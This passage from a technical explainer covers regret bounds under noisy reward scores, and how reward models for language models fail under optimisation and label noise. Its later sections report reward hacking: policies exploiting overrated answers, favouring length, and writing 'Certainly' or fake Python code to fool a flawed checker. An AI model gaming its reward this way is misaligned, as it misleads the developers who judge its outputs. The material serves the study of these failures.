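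The formula also shows that this method's guarantee is never weaker than the general limit. If a policy is best under a learned reward, no other policy does better under that reward, and the given scores differ from the learned ones by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst-case regret is therefore at most $(\delta+\varepsilon)\sum_i|\lambda_i|$, and the sum is at most 2 when both policies lie in the convex hull of the scored runs.

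An older criterion, maximin, picks the policy whose lowest possible value is highest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, first presented in 2009) argues that this is too conservative when the reward is uncertain. Suppose a road route is worth between 3 and 9 and a gravel route between 3.5 and 4, independently of each other. Maximin picks gravel because 3.5 is more than 3. But gravel could be as much as 5.5 worse than road, while road could be at most 1 worse than gravel.

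### When the assumed limit is wrong

If the organisers trust the reviewer more and assume $\delta = 0.5$, the weight of road must lie between 0.35 and 0.45 and the weight of gravel between 0.45 and 0.55. No consistent reward gives road a higher weight than gravel, so B's worst-case regret is zero and the method certifies B as optimal. But the true weights lie outside the smaller square, and B loses 0.6.

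If no weights are consistent with the scores, either $\delta$ is too small or the reward is not linear in the features. Finding consistent weights is no evidence that $\delta$ is large enough, and neither is a good fit. For example, the biased reviewer's scores are consistent with exactly one reward when $\delta = 0$, and that reward is wrong.

Even when errors are random, the set can be non-empty but exclude the true weight. Suppose a reviewer scores ten all-road runs with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the organisers assume a limit of 0.9. There is a 65% chance that at least one error exceeds 0.9 in size, which excludes the true weight. In only 26% of cases is the set empty, which shows the organisers that their limit is too low. In another 39%, the set contains some weights but not the true one. With 60 runs, the set is empty about 99% of the time, but only because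 the errors are independent and reach both ends of their range.

Overstating the limit is safer than understating it because it keeps the true weights in the set, but it also keeps wrong weights that further scores can never exclude. This happens, for example, if the organisers assume a limit of 1.5 when no error exceeds 1.

### How quickly the set shrinks

Control engineers have used the same construction, which they call set-membership estimation, for decades to find the unknown parameters of machines. Li and colleagues prove how fast the set shrinks when the bound is known and the errors meet the same conditions as in their method for estimating the bound. Their Theorem 3.1 limits the probability that two parameter values a given distance apart both remain in the set. For uniformly distributed errors and many other bounded ones, the size of the set falls roughly as $1/T$, where $T$ is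 the number of observations, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for the error of least squares.

Each all-road run has a road total of 10, so the weights consistent with the scores range from (highest score − 1)/10 to (lowest score + 1)/10. As scores accumulate, the highest and lowest errors approach +1 and −1, and the interval narrows to the true weight. Its average width after $n$ scores is $0.4/(n+1)$.

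| Scores | Average width of the consistent interval | Width of a 95% interval around the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0072 |

Halving the uncertainty takes about twice as many scores when using the set of values consistent with the error limit, and four times as many when using the mean. Yi, Lu and Yu (2026), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises*, prove the same advantage for systems in which the input multiplies the state.

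The more features there are, the more scores are needed before the bound proved by Li and colleagues is smaller than the one for least squares. Applied to $T$ scores with $k$ features, their bound scales as $k^2/T$, compared with $\sqrt{k/T}$ for least squares. Ignoring constants and logarithms, theirs is smaller only after about $k^3$ scores, which is 125 for five features and a million for 100. Li and colleagues suspect that their bound is too pessimistic about the effect of adding features, since their simulations did not show such a steep dependence.

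Their Theorem 3.4 shows that when the assumed bound is too large, the set shrinks at the same rate, but towards a remainder proportional to the overstatement. If the organisers assume 1.5 for the all-road runs when the true bound is 1, the interval never becomes narrower than $2\times0.5/10 = 0.1$, however many runs the reviewer scores.

The rate at which the set shrinks also depends on how often errors come close to the bound. Xu and Li (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, show that if the chance of an error within a small distance $x$ of the bound is proportional to $x^p$, the set shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/p}$. The average of two evenly spread errors comes close to the bound only if both do, so averaging two reviewers' scores gives $p = 2$ and removes the advantage over least squares. With four reviewers, $p = 4$ and the set shrinks more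 slowly than the least-squares error. Organisers who use this method should enter each reviewer's score as a separate pair of inequalities instead of averaging the scores first. A single reviewer's error will also seldom come near its bound if it is the sum of several small independent errors.

These rates do not apply to a shared bias, but the set of consistent rewards still contains the true one. If the reviewer who over-credits gravel scores another thousand runs like the first three, the square of consistent rewards for $\delta = 1$ stays the same size, with the true weights at one corner. A least-squares confidence interval based on typical reviewer noise would narrow around the wrong weights.

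When bias and random error occur together, collecting more scores removes only the effect of the random part. Suppose each score of the road and gravel runs contains the original bias plus an independent error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the organisers assume a limit of 1.5. Scores of the road run eventually range from 3.5 to 4.5. The road weights consistent with these scores range from $(4.5-1.5)/10 = 0.3$ to $(3.5+1.5)/10 = 0.5$, and the gravel weights from 0.4 to 0.6. This is the same square as before, so B's worst-case regret settles at 0.6 and A's at 1.8.

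### Sets of rewards from demonstrations

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe a recent shift in inverse reinforcement learning towards learning every reward that could explain a behaviour. They report no consensus on which of these rewards to use afterwards. Minimising worst-case regret selects a policy without first choosing a single reward.

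Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect demonstrators to build a set of possible rewards. Someone declares how far each demonstrator's behaviour may fall short of the best, and each declaration becomes a linear constraint on the reward. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can identify the best behaviour even if nobody demonstrated anything close to it, provided that the demonstrators differ in the right ways and the declared limits are nearly exact. They also construct cases in which two standard methods that fit a single reward keep a fixed error, while the error limit for the set can be made arbitrarily small.

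These guarantees assume that every declared limit allows the true reward, so they can fail if a limit is set too low, as with an understated $\delta$. Scores can rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, which demonstrations never can. In the vehicle example, equal weights for road and gravel are consistent with the scores only when $\delta$ is at least 0.5.

### Finding the policy

Finding the worst loss of one candidate policy against another means solving a linear programme with one variable per feature and two inequalities per score. This is easy for a short list of candidates, since comparing three of them in both directions takes only six small programmes.

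Searching over all policies is much harder. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that the problem is NP-hard in the worst case. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos, Spaan and Lukina (2026) prove that when the transitions may also be uncertain, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even for a finite list of possible models.

The method of Regan and Boutilier alternates between two problems. The first is a linear programme that finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a short list of rewards. The second searches all rewards consistent with the error limit for the one that gives that policy the most regret, and adds it to the list. When the second problem finds no regret larger than the worst case from the first, the policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret over all consistent rewards. The second problem takes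 most of the time because it has to choose a reward and a rival policy together.

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, speed up this step by first listing the policies that are optimal under at least one consistent reward. Only these can be the rival that causes the largest regret, so a small linear programme for each one replaces the joint search. The length of the list depends mainly on the number of unknown reward parameters. In random tasks with 64 states, they found these averages:

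| Reward parameters | Policies on the list | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Even on today's faster computers, the growth would still make an exact calculation infeasible with the 63,000 image features of Burchfiel and colleagues, though it is manageable for a handful of terrain types. A partial list of policies often gives a close approximation. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add policies to the list and remove others as new information about the reward comes in.

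### Which scores to check

Worst-case regret can also show which score is most worth checking carefully. Suppose the organisers can establish the true score of one run in the vehicle example. If they learn that the mixed run deserves exactly 4.5, the weights must sum to 0.9, but their difference can still be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.1, so neither policy's worst-case regret changes. If they instead learn that the road run deserves 5, the road weight must be 0.5. A's worst-case regret then falls from 1.8 to 0.6, B's stays at 0.6, and an equal mixture of the two policies has a worst-case regret of 0.3.

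Regan and Boutilier tested this idea with simulated users who answered whether the reward for a given action in a given state was above some number. Their program asked about rewards that were uncertain and that mattered to the current policy or its strongest alternative. In random tasks with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. In a task of allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, it asked about only 12% of them before regret fell almost to zero.

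A program may therefore be able to choose well before people have specified most of the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly restricts pairwise comparisons to runs from policies that could still be optimal, and analyses when those comparisons are enough. However, Regan and Boutilier simulated users who never gave a wrong answer, and they left noisy answers to future work. One wrong answer about a reward can exclude the true reward, just as an understated $\delta$ can.

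### How much caution to buy

As the assumed limit grows, the guarantee becomes easier to believe and less useful. In the vehicle example, the numbers change as follows:

| Assumed $\delta$ | Worst-case regret of A | Worst-case regret of B | Best share of A | Worst-case regret of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 37.5% | 1.13 |
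| 5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 45% | 2.97 |

When $\delta$ is very large, the best mixture approaches a 50/50 split and the scores hardly affect the choice. At $\delta = 5$, even a reward of zero for both surfaces is consistent with the reviewer's scores.

If the reviewer is biased as in the example, the mixture for $\delta = 1$ loses 0.45, which is 0.15 less than the 0.6 that B would lose. If the scores are exactly right, the mixture loses 0.15 and B loses nothing. An organisation that considers both cases equally likely therefore gains nothing on average from the mixture, and one that mostly trusts its reviewers does better with B. The case for the mixture is strongest when a large loss would do disproportionate harm, or when nobody can estimate the probability of the bias.

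Sometimes the organisers can postpone the choice. Lutz and colleagues study cases in which the uncertainty ends shortly before a policy has to run, so people can prepare several policies and then pick one. Across their test problems, adding a second policy reduced the worst-case regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. In the vehicle example, preparing both A and B would eliminate this regret if someone found out before departure which surface the reviewer really prefers.

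If no such check is possible and the organisers cannot easily defend any value of $\delta$, they can calculate how large the errors would have to be to change the decision. The scores favour B over A by 0.6 and the allowance for error is $1.2\,\delta$, so B is certain to be the better policy only if no error exceeds half a point. On a form that accepts half points, rounding alone can cause an error of a quarter of a point. The organisers can then be certain that B is better only if they trust the reviewer's judgment to within the remaining quarter.

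## Judging reward models trained on ratings of language-model outputs

The vehicle's reward was a weighted sum of a few named features. Nobody has a similar list of what makes a chatbot's answer good, so developers train a neural network to predict people's judgments. This reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the learned reward. An answer takes the place of a trajectory, and the policy is the language model that writes the answer.

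### Training and optimising

If people rate answers on a scale, developers can adjust the network to minimise the squared gap between its output and the ratings, as in HelpSteer2. More commonly, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual model of such choices, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, makes the probability of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depend on the difference between their rewards:

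$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50%. If their rewards differ by 1, the predicted chance that the rater chooses the higher-reward output is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers then train the policy to earn a high learned reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the answers have shifted. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the formula for the best policy under this trade-off:

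$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,\hat r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\eta = 1$, three extra points of learned reward make an answer 20 times as likely relative to its rivals. Nobody can sum this formula over all possible texts, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. A simpler method, best-of-$N$, draws $N$ answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

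### What survives of the theorem

Inequality (1), which limits the error on scored runs, holds without assuming linearity. The learned reward is therefore within $\delta+\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every rated answer, whatever kind of network the reward model is.

The three-part split of the policy loss also holds without linearity, so the loss is at most $2e$ if the learned reward is within $e$ of the true reward on every answer the policy could produce. The KL penalty doesn't affect this bound because it is the same under both rewards and cancels.

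For a neural network, small errors on rated answers do not guarantee small errors on unrated ones. In the linear model, scores for the road and gravel runs determine the value of every mixture of the two, but a neural network can match 10,000 rated answers exactly and still assign any score to the next one. Two networks with the same $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ can disagree by five points on an unrated answer, and nobody can tell from the ratings which is right.

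The last layer of a reward model is often linear in the earlier layers' features, so one could freeze those features and calculate coverage factors as before. But the theorem would then require the true reward to be linear in the same features. There is little reason to expect this, because training fits the features to the ratings, including any bias in them.

A bound on the average error gives a weaker guarantee. Let $\bar e$ be the average absolute gap between learned and true reward on the starting model's answers. When best-of-$N$ fails to pick the best candidate, it loses at most the error on the answer it picked plus the error on the best one. These two errors add up to no more than the total error over all $N$ candidates, which averages $N\bar e$, so the expected loss is at most $N\bar e$. With $\bar e = 0.05$ on a 10-point scale, choosing among 10 answers loses at most half a point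 on average. With 1,000 answers the bound is 50 points, which is uninformative because it exceeds the whole scale.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Optimisation makes a policy more likely to produce answers with a high learned reward. Some of these answers have a high reward because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. Underrating an answer makes the policy less likely to produce it, so errors that average zero across all answers do not average zero across the answers the policy favours.

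Suppose the true values of the starting model's ordinary answers are spread evenly between 4 and 6 points, and the reward model scores these answers perfectly. One answer in a thousand is strange and worth 2 points. The reward model, which was trained on nothing like these strange answers, gives half of them 7 and the other half −3. Across all answers, its average error is zero and its average absolute error is 0.005.

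| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking an overrated strange answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5.82 | 5.80 |
| 100 | 4.9% | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 6.39 | 4.42 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 6.99 | 2.03 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward peaks early and then falls sharply. A test on 500 random answers would probably miss the problem, because there is a 61% chance that none of them is strange.

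Rare large errors cause the collapse in true reward. If true rewards and errors were independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, on average a fifth of any gain in learned reward would be error, but the true reward would keep rising.

Real reward models can show the same rise and fall. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label the data and judge the results. As the policy moved away from the starting model, the gold reward grew like the square root of the KL divergence between them, then declined.

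Reinforcement learning changes which answers the policy writes, so an error rate measured before training may be a poor guide to errors on the trained policy's answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of automatic checkers that score language models during training. One checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

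### Correcting for the shift

The obvious remedy is to collect new ratings of the policy's current answers, which is slow and expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons instead. They retrain the reward model after a stretch of policy training, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is more likely to write. In its pure form, the weight on a pair is

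$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\pi_0(y'\mid x)}.$$

Reweighting matters because the network cannot represent the human reward exactly, and the approximation that fits best on the starting model's answers differs from the one that fits best on the new policy's. Ackermann and colleagues show that this difference can remain even with unlimited comparisons.

On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, standard training produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Two rounds of retraining raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three repetitions. The gains on a chatbot task were about three percentage points.

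Much of the improvement seems to come from another change. After each round, the method penalises distance from the latest policy instead of from the starting model. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights also varied little, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 for stability, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01.

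The method addresses the reward model's fitting errors on the policy's new answers, and its theorem bounds the reward model's training loss, not the policy's loss. It does not address scoring errors, because reweighting a mistaken comparison does not correct it. In the main experiments, the same gold reward model was used to label the data and evaluate the results, so there was no scoring error.

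### Noise in pairwise labels

Pairwise labels have no direct counterpart of $\delta$, because a choice between two answers can only be right or wrong, while a rating can be off by two points. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any label. Scaling up the differences between rewards wouldn't either, if people always chose the better answer.

The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale of rewards by how often people choose one answer over another. If they choose an answer 73% of the time, its reward is about 1 higher than the other's, so an error in reward corresponds to a shift in how often people choose an answer. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, raters' working conditions move a preference from 50% to 53%, which changes the fitted difference in reward by $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$.

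If the difference in learned reward between any two answers to the same prompt is within $e$ of the true difference, the policy loss is at most $e$. Limiting the error on each answer separately to $e$ gives a bound of $2e$, because the errors on two answers can add up. It is still hard to confirm that the limit on differences holds, since nobody can check every pair.

"Noise" can mean two things here. In the Bradley–Terry model, careful people still disagree about close calls, and their disagreement tells the network that the answers are close. In a flip-rate model, a label has some probability $q$ of being reversed regardless of the answers. If people truly prefer an answer with probability $p$, the data show

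$$q + (1-2q)\,p.$$

If each preference label is flipped with probability $q = 0.2$, a true preference of 90% appears as 74%, and the fitted reward difference shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0. The better answer still has the higher reward as long as $q$ is below one half and the same for every pair.

The rate of labeling errors is probably not the same for every pair of answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more noise, and estimates that 39% of the 321,600 human labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, are noisy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which labels are wrong. In an experiment by Aouad and colleagues, Bradley–Terry sampling reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly where the answers were close, and the reward models still learned well.

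Randomly swapped labels can also cause a systematic error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on reward models trained on HH-RLHF with increasing shares of the labels swapped at random. For a small network, swapping 16% of labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers; for a larger one, it took 33%. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that point the labels contained no information, but the network still ranked answers partly by length. A policy optimised against that network could learn to write longer answers even though no labeller had asked for them.

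### How much more noisy comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy can improve when its developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of $K$. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in true reward is at most

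$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from counting the compared answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The linear model is the opposite extreme, since a few scores determine every value.

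With $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 0.001$, the limit is $3.6\,\sigma$, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it to $3.8\,\sigma$. Increasing the KL divergence beyond about 6.4 cannot raise the limit. Bradley–Terry noise does not change the rate of growth, because repeated comparisons average it out.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$N$ achieved. A curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. A curve in $\ln M$ fit slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels and almost as well in the other cases, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

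Developers can't determine their own best stopping point from these results alone. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold reward, which developers lack. They also tested only independent noise, not errors that labellers share.

### When labellers misjudge the system

Labellers can share an error because of what they believe about the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeller who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference can go over the cliff if it drives imperfectly.

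Their theorem concerns the value of an action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. Suppose the labeller's belief about one action in one state differs by $\delta_Q$ from the ideal belief. Then the trained policy loses at most

$$\frac{\delta_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy that any labelling of the same pairs could have produced. The mistaken belief can change the policy's choice only in that state, each visit costs at most $\delta_Q$, and the discounted number of visits is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta_Q = 0.5$, the limit is 5.

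$\delta_Q$ is an error in a belief about the future, whereas $\delta$ is an error in scoring a finished run. The theorem also assumes noiseless preferences, single-step pairs, and a policy that stores a separate choice for every state. A neural network doesn't store its choices separately, so a mistake in one state can change its behaviour in others.

Dandekar and colleagues extend the limit to several mistaken beliefs by using the largest one. This makes the limit too low when two mistakes affect the same state. If the labeller undervalues the best action by $\delta_Q$ and overvalues another by the same amount, each visit to that state can lose up to $2\delta_Q$ in value. The limit should then include the factor of 2 in Singh and Yee's theorem.

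In a simulated grid with cliffs, labels based on correct beliefs about the agent's movement usually led to higher returns. When the agent moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with these labels and −8.45 with labels based on the false belief that it moved flawlessly. When it moved at random 10% of the time, the labels based on the false belief did better, with an average return of 3.11 compared with 1.47.

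A human study tested whether such beliefs affect labels. Participants watched a simulated car drive either well or badly and then chose between faster and more cautious driving, with 46 people in each group. Those who had seen bad driving favoured caution more ($p = 0.015$), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis kept only answers given with very high confidence. The result suggests that organisers can introduce a shared bias through the examples they show.

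### Noisy rewards of 0 and 1

In mathematics and programming, a checking program or a reward model often assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A single wrong verdict then makes $\delta$ equal to 1, the whole range of the reward, so the worst-case theorem gives no useful bound.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyse random mistakes instead. GRPO is a training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the judge accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average gap between the rewards of correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

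$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

For rates of 0.1 and 0.2, $J$ is 0.7. The policy still learns in the right direction, but the signal is weaker relative to the KL penalty, so training settles at a lower accuracy in the paper's model.

Their correction subtracts $\rho^+$ from each reward and divides by $J$, much as CleanRM corrects labels. The subtraction has no effect in the simpler version of GRPO, which already compares each reward with the group's average. When one pair of rates applies to all prompts, as in their experiments, the division only multiplies the reward signal by $1/J$, which has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. That would explain why a small Llama model, surprisingly, did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with corrected rewards (71.0%) than with perfect rewards (65.7%). It reached 59.8% with uncorrected noisy rewards. A weaker penalty might have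 improved the run with perfect rewards too.

The correction also helped with real reward models. One of them accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, and correcting for these errors raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. El Mansouri and colleagues measured these error rates on about 1,500 answers, creating the wrong ones by changing numbers in correct solutions. A policy in training may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

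*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports similar success. The noise was again random, with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and the paper's two corrections brought average results on six mathematics benchmarks close to those of training with clean rewards.

### Random or systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compare random and systematic errors by training language models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Random mistakes at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. A checker that always rejected correct answers in one format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

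Systematically accepting wrong answers did far more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models had learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A rare trigger can be enough to cause collapse if the policy can learn to produce it and is rewarded for doing so. Egashira and colleagues found that one error pattern caused collapse, while a variant with a strictly higher error rate only held accuracy back.

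Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion across their 58 studies, but they also list cases where random errors were serious. One model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, while another collapsed at an error rate of 30%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models trained on HelpSteer2 ratings with added errors, seems to support the opposite conclusion. A systematic shift in the ratings barely changed the models' accuracy on two benchmarks. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on one benchmark to 0.80, and replacing all of them lowered it to 0.53, close to chance.

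The two findings are compatible. A shift that moves ratings in the same direction largely cancels when the model compares answers, as the generous reviewer's extra point did when the planner compared road and gravel, but an error attached to a particular word, style or surface remains. Benchmark accuracy is also measured on fixed answers, before training a policy on the reward model can expose its weaknesses.

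The most harmful error is therefore one that gives undeserved reward to something the policy can easily produce more of. The evidence comes from experiments with automatic checkers and deliberately added errors. Human raters who favour long or confident answers would give the policy the same kind of error to exploit, but these experiments do not measure how large it is.

### What to ask for

If the learned reward is within $e$ of the truth on every possible answer, the loss is at most $2e$, but no finite test can establish that the reward is this accurate on every answer. Someone assessing a reward model can instead ask for evidence that supports narrower conclusions.

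| Ask for | What a good answer would license |
|---|---|
| New human ratings of answers from the trained policy and the starting model, with the source hidden | A claim about which of the two raters prefer on these prompts. With 200 answers from each and ratings as spread out as HelpSteer2's, the difference has a standard error of about 0.13 points. A bias that the raters share remains. |
| The gap between learned reward and new ratings on the trained policy's answers, with its sign | An estimate of how far optimisation has inflated the learned reward. A small gap supports using the model at this level of optimisation, but no further. |
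| The same gap on unused answers from the starting model | Choosing among a few of that model's answers, with an expected loss of at most $N\bar e$ once $\bar e$ includes the raters' own average error. |
| Careful independent judgments of a random sample of the rated answers, and of extra samples that differ in length, confidence and style | A limit on the error in most ratings, and a correction for any bias the comparison reveals. Without such judgments, any value of $\delta$ is an assumption. |
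| Repeated ratings by the same person and by different people | An estimate of the independent error and of how much further ratings would reduce it. It sets no limit on shared bias. |
| For pairwise labels, how often they are wrong on each type of prompt | A separate correction for each type. A single overall rate supports little more than a change of scale. |
| Learned rewards for the same answers after someone has reworded them | If the rewards hardly change, some confidence that they follow content. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its answers. |
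| New human ratings at several stages of policy training | A stopping point for this reward model, this training method and these prompts. |
| What labellers saw and heard about the system's abilities | If it was accurate, less concern that preferences rest on a false picture of what the system can do. |
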